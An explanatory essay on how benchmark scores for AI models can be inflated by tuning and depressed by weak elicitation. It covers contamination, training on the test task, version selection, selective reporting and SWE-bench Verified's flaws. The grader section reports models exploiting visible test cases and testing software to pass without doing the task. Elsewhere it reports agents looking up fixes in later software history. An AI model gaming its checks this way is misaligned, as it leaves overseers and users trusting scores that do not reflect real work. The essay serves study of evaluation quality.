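# Do AI benchmarks overstate the abilities developers train for and understate the ones they do not?

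## What does it mean for an AI test score to be too high or too low?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The well-known benchmark GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the stored one. Benchmarks began as research tools, but their scores now influence decisions about releasing, funding and deploying models. Regulators have also begun to use them, and Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect them to be fundamental to identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act.

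A test score comes out too high when the developer has prepared the model for that particular test, and too low when the testers fail to bring out what the model can do. Scores that are too low matter most for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as attacking computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. Models with excellent scores have often disappointed in real work. Whether to discount their dangerous capabilities by the same amount depends on which abilities each error affects, and how strongly.

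### Training, elicitation and what a test measures

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio and acquires a broad base of information. In post-training, developers refine it for particular uses. They may train it further on material from one field or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they do not. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers and assign rewards automatically.

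A targeted ability is one that developers deliberately train for, such as fixing software bugs. They usually do so because it raises scores on a public benchmark or because customers will pay for it. An untargeted ability is one that no one deliberately trained into the model, though a company may still test for it carefully.

"Ability" here means what a model can do on a kind of task when testers do everything reasonable to bring it out. Testers call that work elicitation, and it includes wording the prompts, choosing the model's tools and computing budget, and sometimes training the model further. The elicitation shortfall is how far a score falls below the model's ability because of incomplete elicitation.

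The quality of elicitation can affect a score more than the choice of model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of that test, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluation group, had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about what a model can do, without an account of the elicitation, is a claim about one test set-up.

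Even with perfect elicitation, a score is only evidence about an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot measure mathematical reasoning directly, as they can height, so they have to infer it from several tests that ought to agree with one another. Social scientists call a quantity of this sort a "construct", and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the articles that introduced the benchmarks offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

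A test can have weak construct validity even when nobody games it. Students take the AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore predicts little about problems with large numbers, where language models struggle. Even an accurate score can be described too broadly. SWE-bench measures whether a model can resolve reported issues in existing software, and *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) objects to the habit of presenting such a result as general coding capability.

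### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation for scores that are too high comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly began to guide policy by monetary aggregates, which measure the amount of money in an economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate whose past relationship with national income looked most stable, hoping that controlling it would help control prices. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

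In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Eriksson and colleagues apply that sentence to AI benchmarks.

Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites later research that found a similar pattern across a range of developed economies, with the targeted aggregate in each country relating to the economy differently from the others. Goodhart's law therefore gives reason to expect a difference between targeted and untargeted measures, but the claim that untargeted measures come out too low needs separate support. Nobody has a motive to distort a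 money-supply figure that no one targets, so it should stay about as good as it was.

Inflation is the part of an AI test score that comes from tuning toward the test and not from the ability being tested. One source is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. Another is training on the test task, in which a developer uses material that resembles a benchmark's tasks but includes none of its questions. This breaks no rule, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish from ordinary training.

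### Errors in both directions

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmark scores can overstate and understate ability at the same time. They say scores can be too high mainly because any task specified precisely enough to benchmark can also be optimised for. Reinforcement learning runs increasingly resemble benchmarks, and leading platforms such as Harbor are used for both testing and training. Keeping the test questions secret gives limited protection, since training tasks may closely resemble them, and some questions leak into the training data anyway, directly or as close paraphrases. Benchmarks can reward harmful behaviour, such as always guessing, which raises a model's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but harms the clinical decisions it might support. They also leave out the vague instructions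 and open-ended settings of real tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues' reasons for understatement have more to do with cost. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which AI agents, meaning models that use software tools over many steps, wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on their own experiment, in which an agent built and published an iPhone app. Such runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so benchmark designers use smaller budgets and simpler tasks. Benchmarks also report average performance, but for a new ability it is often more important to know what a model can do at its best, with enough resources to get round incidental failures. For example, an agent may get stuck on a server fault or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A person could clear these obstacles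 by hand in one run, but it would be impractical to do so in hundreds.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses step-by-step records of agents at work to document scores that were too high and scores that were too low. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers on public web pages, or had looked up the repair in the later history of the software they were fixing. In τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, faulty and ambiguous tasks led to an underestimate of nearly 50% on one measure of success.

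Scores can evidently also be too low on abilities that developers target. The second finding concerns a prominent benchmark of customer service, which is commercially useful work. Writing compilers is programming, which developers train for heavily.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They judge that the tests often seem to overstate usefulness, but they are more worried about tests understating risk than overstating it. Results depend so heavily on the particular examples and prompts that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a model cannot do something dangerous.

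### The argument in three claims

The argument about dangerous capabilities rests on a further claim, that each error mainly affects one class of abilities. Its conclusion is about the benchmark-to-practice gap, the difference between what a score suggests and what the model achieves in real work.

1. Tuning inflates scores on targeted abilities.
2. Weak elicitation depresses scores on untargeted abilities.
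3. Therefore the failures of high-scoring models in practice say little about dangerous capabilities.

No author appears to have stated all three together. The argument combines research on the validity of benchmarks with research on elicitation, in which safety evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute are prominent. Kapoor and colleagues describe both errors, but they do not sort them by whether a developer had targeted the ability, and they draw no such conclusion about danger. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) instead connects benchmark validity with research on alignment failure, where models behave in ways their developers did not intend, and treats both as cases of Goodhart's law.

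The closest statement of the asymmetry is a reader's comment on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter expects large-scale reinforcement learning to elicit ability acceptably well on the kinds of task it uses, but thinks ability on messier real-world tasks, where success is hard to check, may be under-elicited.

The conclusion also assumes that developers do not train for dangerous capabilities, which is not among the three claims. If developers train hard for skill at breaking into computers, perhaps because customers want help with security, scores for that skill could be inflated like any other. Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion would mean only that disappointing performance in offices is a poor reason to feel reassured about dangerous capabilities. It would not show that tests understate those capabilities.

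### Adding up a score

A simple sum keeps the two errors apart:

**score = ability + inflation − elicitation shortfall**

Testers see only the score, and errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a score that matches the ability may still come from a bad test. Chance and faulty grading can also push a score either way. Whether a score is too high or too low also depends on what the testers want to know. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a limit on the amount of text an agent may process. If the test is supposed to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, a limit that stops the agent early makes the score too low. If it is meant to measure what that agent can do under that limit, the score is correct but may not predict anything else.

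The terms can be added only on a common scale. The percentage of tasks solved works as a scale within one test but not across tests, since 30% on a hard test may reflect more ability than 70% on an easy one. Researchers can try to build a shared scale from how models' scores on different benchmarks vary together. If a single statistical dimension accounts for much of that variation, it is called a general factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses existing results to put models on one capability scale, but acknowledges that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. Because such a scale is built from reported scores, any inflation or shortfall in them can carry over to it.

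Suppose a model takes two equally difficult tests, one on coding, which its developer trained it to do, and one on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, which it wasn't trained to do. The table uses invented numbers, given as percentages of tasks, to show two possible explanations for the same laboratory score.

| Test | Ability | Inflation | Elicitation shortfall | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
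| Coding | 60 | 15 | 2 | 73 |
| Laboratory: ability present but under-measured | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Laboratory: ability weak | 32 | 0 | 2 | 30 |

A company now uses the model on its own code and finds that it completes 45% of the jobs, 28 points below the coding score. Subtracting 28 points from the laboratory score as well would give an estimate of 2% for that ability, when the true figure is 50% or 32%. Only 13 of the 28 points come from error in the coding score. The other 15 come from the company's work being harder or messier than the test, and some of that difficulty might also apply in a laboratory.

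People who claim that tests understate untargeted abilities can easily confuse the two laboratory cases. When an ability is weak because nobody trained it, the test is accurate, since 30 is close to 32. Better prompts and tools will add little, though a later training run might improve the ability. When the ability is present in the model but under-measured, a user who puts in more effort than the testers did may reach it. Testers can tell the cases apart by improving the elicitation and seeing whether the score rises. A score that doesn't rise is weaker evidence than one that does, because someone may still find a better method.

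For cases where nobody has done that work, the LessWrong commenter proposes a rough upper bound, which conservatively assumes that better elicitation could raise the model's performance on messy tasks to its level on the kinds of task it trained on. In the example, this would cap the laboratory ability at 73%, or at 60% if the coding score were corrected first. The rule is defensible as a precaution but would give a poor estimate, because it treats every weakness on untrained tasks as a failure of elicitation. For the weak laboratory ability, even the corrected cap is nearly twice the true figure.

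## How does tuning toward a benchmark raise the score more than the ability?

Fifteen of the 73 points on the invented coding test were inflation. A developer can add them in six ways: by training on the test's own questions, training on tasks that resemble them, running reinforcement learning in environments built like the test, picking the version that happened to score best, publishing only favourable results, or rewarding a model that satisfies the grader without doing the task. Some of these methods also make the model better at the work.

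### Contamination

Developers gather much of their pre-training text from the web, where many benchmarks are freely available, so test questions can end up in the training data unintentionally. A model trained on a question and its answer may later reproduce the answer without working it out. It earns the point but would do no better on a new question of the same kind, so almost none of the rise in score reflects real ability.

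Researchers can estimate the effect by comparing models' scores on the original questions with their scores on new ones of equal difficulty. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* reports that several models from 2024, including Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, scored as much as 10 percent higher on the original GSM8K problems than on similar new ones. The models had apparently seen the test questions or others much like them.

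Questions can leak even when a test has no fixed list of them. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Companies can collect the requests sent to their models, so a model trained on one month's requests will get some of them again the next month.

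### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) coined the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and collected examples from developers' technical reports. Qwen's developers included instruction data (requests paired with good answers) in pre-training. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark results to choose between different mixtures of data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. It ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and keeps the tenth of the text that the classifier scores highest.

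Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know how much of the apparent progress in language models came from such preparation. They took 56 base models, which have been through pre-training only, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, roughly when technical reports began to mention these practices. Because a model with more computing behind it should score higher anyway, they fitted this equation to the results:

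**A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r**

Here A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing used in pre-training, r is the score from random guessing, and c marks the amount of computing at which scores start to rise above guessing. The slope α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

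They then trained all 56 models on the same practice material for each test before testing them again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance. Older models gained far more from the extra training, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points. Newer models gained little, presumably because their developers had already given them similar practice.

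Newer models differ from older ones in other ways, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the lead using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the practice material and compared them with the originals. The copies led by about as much as the newer models had, and the lead disappeared once the copies and the originals got the same further training.

They also changed the form of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually check which possible answer the model rates as the most likely continuation, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead in that form, but led by 11 or 12 points when the same questions appeared as multiple choice. Memorising the questions should have helped in both forms, so practice at multiple choice is the better explanation.

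| Comparison | Test | Lead before equal preparation | Size of difference afterwards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Newer models against older | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models against older | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned old models against originals | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned old models against originals | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer models against older | ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
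| Newer models against older | HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

It is fairly accurate to say that the newer models' MMLU scores were 7 points too high. People cite MMLU as a test of knowledge, and when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran it without the list of options, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. They were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily know more. Their GSM8K scores were not 19 points too high, however, because a newer model does solve more word problems for a user who types one in. The older models could do as well after fine-tuning, so much of that gap came from ability they already had but didn't show, although with 600,000 examples the fine-tuning may have taught them some of it. Training on the test task can thus mislead people about which model is better even when neither score is too high.

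Preparing the models equally also changed their ranking. On GSM8K they moved an average of 7.7 places, and one moved 21. Before this preparation, Qwen 1.5 looked like the best of three model families, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve. The improvement since November 2023 in scores for a given amount of computing shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

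The experiment also bears on "emergence", in which abilities seem absent in small models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. The older models scored at chance on MMLU until pre-training used about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about a twenty-third as many. A straight line against the logarithm of pre-training operations then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. The jump on MMLU persisted when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a measure that gives partial credit, although some researchers had attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. A model that scores no better than guessing may therefore lack practice with the task more than ability.

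#### Why it is not cheating

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is "not a malpractice". A base model only learns to predict the next piece of text, so developers have good reason to train it on things people will ask it to do. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban. They compare the practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

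Equal preparation follows the same principle, but it takes computing power and a large supply of suitable examples. For many tasks, those examples do not exist or belong to one company. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Benchmarks meant to capture similar skills often rank models in contradictory ways, but giving every model the same fine-tuning on each benchmark brought the rankings closer together. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning at test time instead of training data, which brought the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, into line. Both methods compare what Zhang and colleagues call "model potential", which is more useful to a company choosing a model to build on than to someone who will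 use the model as it comes.

#### An experiment with Chatbot Arena data

Singh and colleagues measured how much this kind of training can raise a score. They fine-tuned three versions of a model from the company Cohere, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from Chatbot Arena. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and another AI model compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve with more Arena data (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively).

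LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard uses a fixed list of requests and no human votes, so the result does not show what would happen on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate 98.6% with the leaderboard's, but by Goodhart's law that correlation could weaken once developers train for the test. MMLU is also an imperfect check, because a model could get better at answering open requests without learning new facts. The experiment still shows that a modest amount of training, without careful optimisation, can more than double a model's win rate on ArenaHard and leave its MMLU score unchanged.

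### Reinforcement learning in environments built like benchmarks

A reinforcement learning environment consists of tasks, the tools a model may use on them, and a program that checks the outcome. Stephen Yang, an engineer at a company that makes such environments, describes both environments and benchmarks in Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write* as ways to "quantitatively measure the performance of an LM at a task". A developer who wants a higher score on a coding benchmark can have new tasks written in the same form and train on them. This is easier because Harbor is used for both testing and training, an overlap that Kapoor and colleagues noted.

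Training teaches the model some of the skill itself, such as tracing a fault through unfamiliar code or recovering from a failed attempt. The model can also learn habits that suit the training environment, such as how long to keep trying, what format to use for the checker and when to stop. Both raise the score on a benchmark with the same tools and kind of checker. In a company with different tools, vague instructions and no checker, the habits may be useless or even a hindrance.

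It is hard to establish how much of a score gain comes from tuning toward the benchmark and how much from greater ability. The figures from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues come from fine-tuning on examples, mostly with models from 2024 or earlier, and provide little evidence about long reinforcement learning runs. Their method would also be hard to apply to such runs, because outsiders cannot give rival models the same practice when a developer's tasks are proprietary.

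### Choosing the best-scoring version

Singh and colleagues write that a company typically finishes development with several versions of a model that perform about equally well overall but have different strengths. If it releases the one with the highest benchmark score, that score will tend to be too high, even if none of the versions was trained for the test.

Suppose there are n versions, all with the same ability a. Version i gets a score of a + eᵢ, where eᵢ is luck. Assume that the luck of each version is independent and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The highest score is then a plus the largest of the n pieces of luck. The probability that all n fall below x standard deviations is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single one does. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest, and its average is

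**expected excess = σ · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx = σ · kₙ**

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of x. The multiplier kₙ is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty. With ten versions and a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score will on average be 2 × 1.54, or about 3.1 points above its ability.

Two points of noise is realistic, since a model that answers 70% of questions correctly on a 500-question test has a sampling error of about that size. In practice all the versions answer the same questions, so they share some of the noise, and the shared part does not affect which version scores highest. If half the variance is shared, the excess falls to about 2.2 points. Even that may matter when the leading models score almost the same. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had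 become highly saturated, meaning that they no longer separated the best models well.

Versions usually differ in ability, so some of the gain is real. If their true abilities vary with standard deviation τ, the winner's score will exceed the average by kₙ√(σ² + τ²), and a fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that gap will come from ability. With ten versions and both standard deviations at 2 points, the winner scores about 4.4 points above the average, half from ability and half from luck.

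#### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues studied what happened when companies could choose in this way on Chatbot Arena. They examined about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4, or 43 including the site's separate vision leaderboard. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. No academic laboratory appeared to have tested any privately.

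The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for its opponents' strength. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%. To measure luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

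Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing many versions, but they report inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that this effect shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise.

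The formula for the selection effect helps to judge between them. LMArena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points per score. The identical copies had margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if these are the usual 95% intervals. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would need a standard deviation of 65, which is plausible only if the versions differ greatly in quality. LMArena is therefore right that the largest figure exaggerates the role of luck. But it does not answer the objection by pointing out that the margins overlap, because a company that publishes the best of many results is exploiting ordinary noise.

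LMArena denies favouring anyone. It says that its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena has promised to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes after release. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by an earlier reply from LMArena because he thought it did not address the central complaint, that companies could pick their highest score and quietly withdraw the rest.

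New votes correct for luck, whereas rerunning a benchmark with fixed questions can leave much of it in place. But new votes cannot correct for a version that appeals more to the site's voters than to other users. Singh and colleagues note that the voters lean toward software developers and that the site limits requests to 12,000 characters. A company that picks these voters' favourite version may have found a better model for them, and its score will hold up, but a hospital or a bank may see no benefit.

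### Publishing the best results

A company can also make a model look better by choosing which results to report and which test conditions to use. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) examined the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models within about a week in September 2026. The four companies reported scores between 67.4% and 75.4% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. They had taken many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or one another's announcements, so the tables do not show the results of a single experiment, even though they look as if they do.

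Marie does not object to reusing a score if the conditions are the same. But the new model often gets the latest harness (the software that supplies a model with instructions, tools and time limits), a long search for good settings and the highest reasoning effort, while its rivals are listed with older results or results obtained at lower effort. These conditions can affect scores more than the differences between models that the tables are meant to show. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 75.4% on the benchmark OSWorld 2.0 in two of the tables and 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, Anthropic reported 26.9% for the same model and Meta reported 50.3%. Meta published the higher score for a competitor's model, so these discrepancies don't always favor the company that publishes the table.

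Better settings bring out real ability, and a developer's best run may be closer to what the model can do than a careless test by someone else. But the model's lead over its rivals is misleading, because the rivals did not get the same effort. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the highest score also benefits from luck, as happens when choosing among versions of a model.

### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

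The grader, the program or model that decides whether an answer counts, usually checks something easier to observe than the task itself, such as whether repaired software passes a set of tests. A model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task, and training that rewards whatever passes may strengthen this behaviour. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report of leading models that exploited the testing software or test cases they could see, but caution that such examples do not show how common the behaviour is. Points gained this way reflect no ability at the task, although the model may need some skill to find the weakness in the check.

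According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4*, the engineer and podcaster Shawn Wang estimates that about half of the code that passes SWE-bench could not be merged into a real project. This is one practitioner's estimate, and it covers more than exploitation of the benchmark, since code can fix a fault honestly and still be too badly written to keep.

Graders can also reject correct work. In its account of a 2026 conference talk, AI Engineer (2026) describes an AutomationBench task whose grader accepted a phone number in only one format, which the instructions did not specify. Two Anthropic models, Haiku and the stronger Fable, both scored 20%. Haiku had made real mistakes, but Fable had done the task correctly 80% of the time and lost points for its formatting. A developer who trained Fable on that format could raise its score by 60 percentage points without making it better at office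 work, and the new score would be more accurate.

### When tuning does no harm

Tuning is harmless when the developer trains the skill that users want and the test covers that skill fairly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the example of labelling legal texts, where a specialised model may be preferable to a general one. Tuning for multiple-choice questions is different, because few people need a model to pick from four options. Testing the same skill in another format can show whether the gain carries over.

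Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study of training on the test task, examines why benchmarks worked for so long despite heavy tuning. His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, discusses ImageNet, an image classification benchmark that researchers competed over for nearly a decade. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image datasets, though their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. The main ImageNet-era designs also ranked in the same order when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset built to be different from ImageNet.

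In a traditional benchmark of this kind, everyone starts from the same training data, but language model developers choose their own. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student may beat a stronger one by cramming. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview in Quanta Magazine, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and gives his current view that they are fundamentally broken but can still be fixed.

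Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, argues that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. A developer who wants to know whether a change in training helped mainly needs the test to rank the old and new models correctly, but the test must also measure something worth improving. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means making repeated small changes to raise a score. Someone who needs to know whether a model can do a particular job, or help with a particular attack, depends on the level of the score as well as the ranking, and the level did not carry over reliably even in the ImageNet years.

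## How much are frontier models' headline scores inflated?

If developers tune their models toward the benchmarks they advertise, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Researchers at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, made this comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They found a small difference that may be due to chance. Google DeepMind, one of the developers under scrutiny, paid for the work.

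### Reported and unreported benchmarks

The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, but most models had taken only some of the tests. To put them all on one scale, they assumed that each score follows this equation:

**score = σ(α · (C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers used the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Because the units are arbitrary, they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, the anchor, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their main scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55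 units a year.

They then counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had published a result on it. Because the unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, they kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later and compared the nine remaining reported ones with ten unreported ones. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group, using the same anchor for both, and repeated this with different anchors. On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks.

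The researchers describe this difference as a sixth of a year's progress. At the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, it is 0.22 of a year, or about two and a half months. A sixth would fit the faster rate of 0.69 units a year that the researchers estimate for the period after April 2024. The difference is small compared with a year's progress but large compared with the gaps between the leading models, since the ten best were within about 0.2 units of one another.

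To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers split the benchmarks at random many times and counted how often the two halves differed by at least as much as in the actual split. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and averaged 0.22, so the result is not statistically significant. But with so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect. If the random differences are roughly normally distributed, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of at least 0.10 units. A true difference of 0.3 units, more than half a year's progress, would then also fit the data.

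A single published result is also weak evidence that a developer tuned its model for a benchmark. The nine reported benchmarks include Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that developers usually run to assess risk rather than to advertise. GSO-Bench, which tests whether a model can make software run faster, counts as unreported, though training for other coding benchmarks probably helps with it. Both cases make the reported and unreported groups more alike than they should be. The researchers also excluded systems built for one benchmark, such as the many agents designed for SWE-bench Verified, because they wanted representative estimates of capability.

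A more serious problem is that the equation cannot distinguish inflation shared by all models from an easier benchmark. Suppose tuning raises every model's effective capability on a benchmark by the same amount, δ. The score becomes σ(α · (C + δ − D)), which equals σ(α · (C − (D − δ))). The fit will therefore lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leave the capability estimates almost unchanged. Inflation in the anchor's own scores doesn't help detect this, because the anchor is in both groups and its effect cancels. The comparison can at best detect inflation that differs from model to model, but the major developers all train for much the same well-known tests.

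The 0.12 figure could also be too high as an estimate of inflation. Developers report coding and mathematics tests partly because customers want those skills, and their models may really be better at them. The equation cannot separate greater ability from tuning. For instance, several Claude models scored higher than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which tests recognition of places in pictures, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code, which could mean more skill, more inflation or both.

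### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, one of the nine reported benchmarks, has errors that can raise or lower scores. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue description and the unrepaired code, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 earlier problems, after three experts had reviewed each one. In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting the scores and urged other developers to do the same, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

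The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each. OpenAI found that 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks required particular implementation details, and those for 18.8% checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

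Faulty tests of this kind lower honest scores. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug but never guessed an unstated requirement would score about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

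OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

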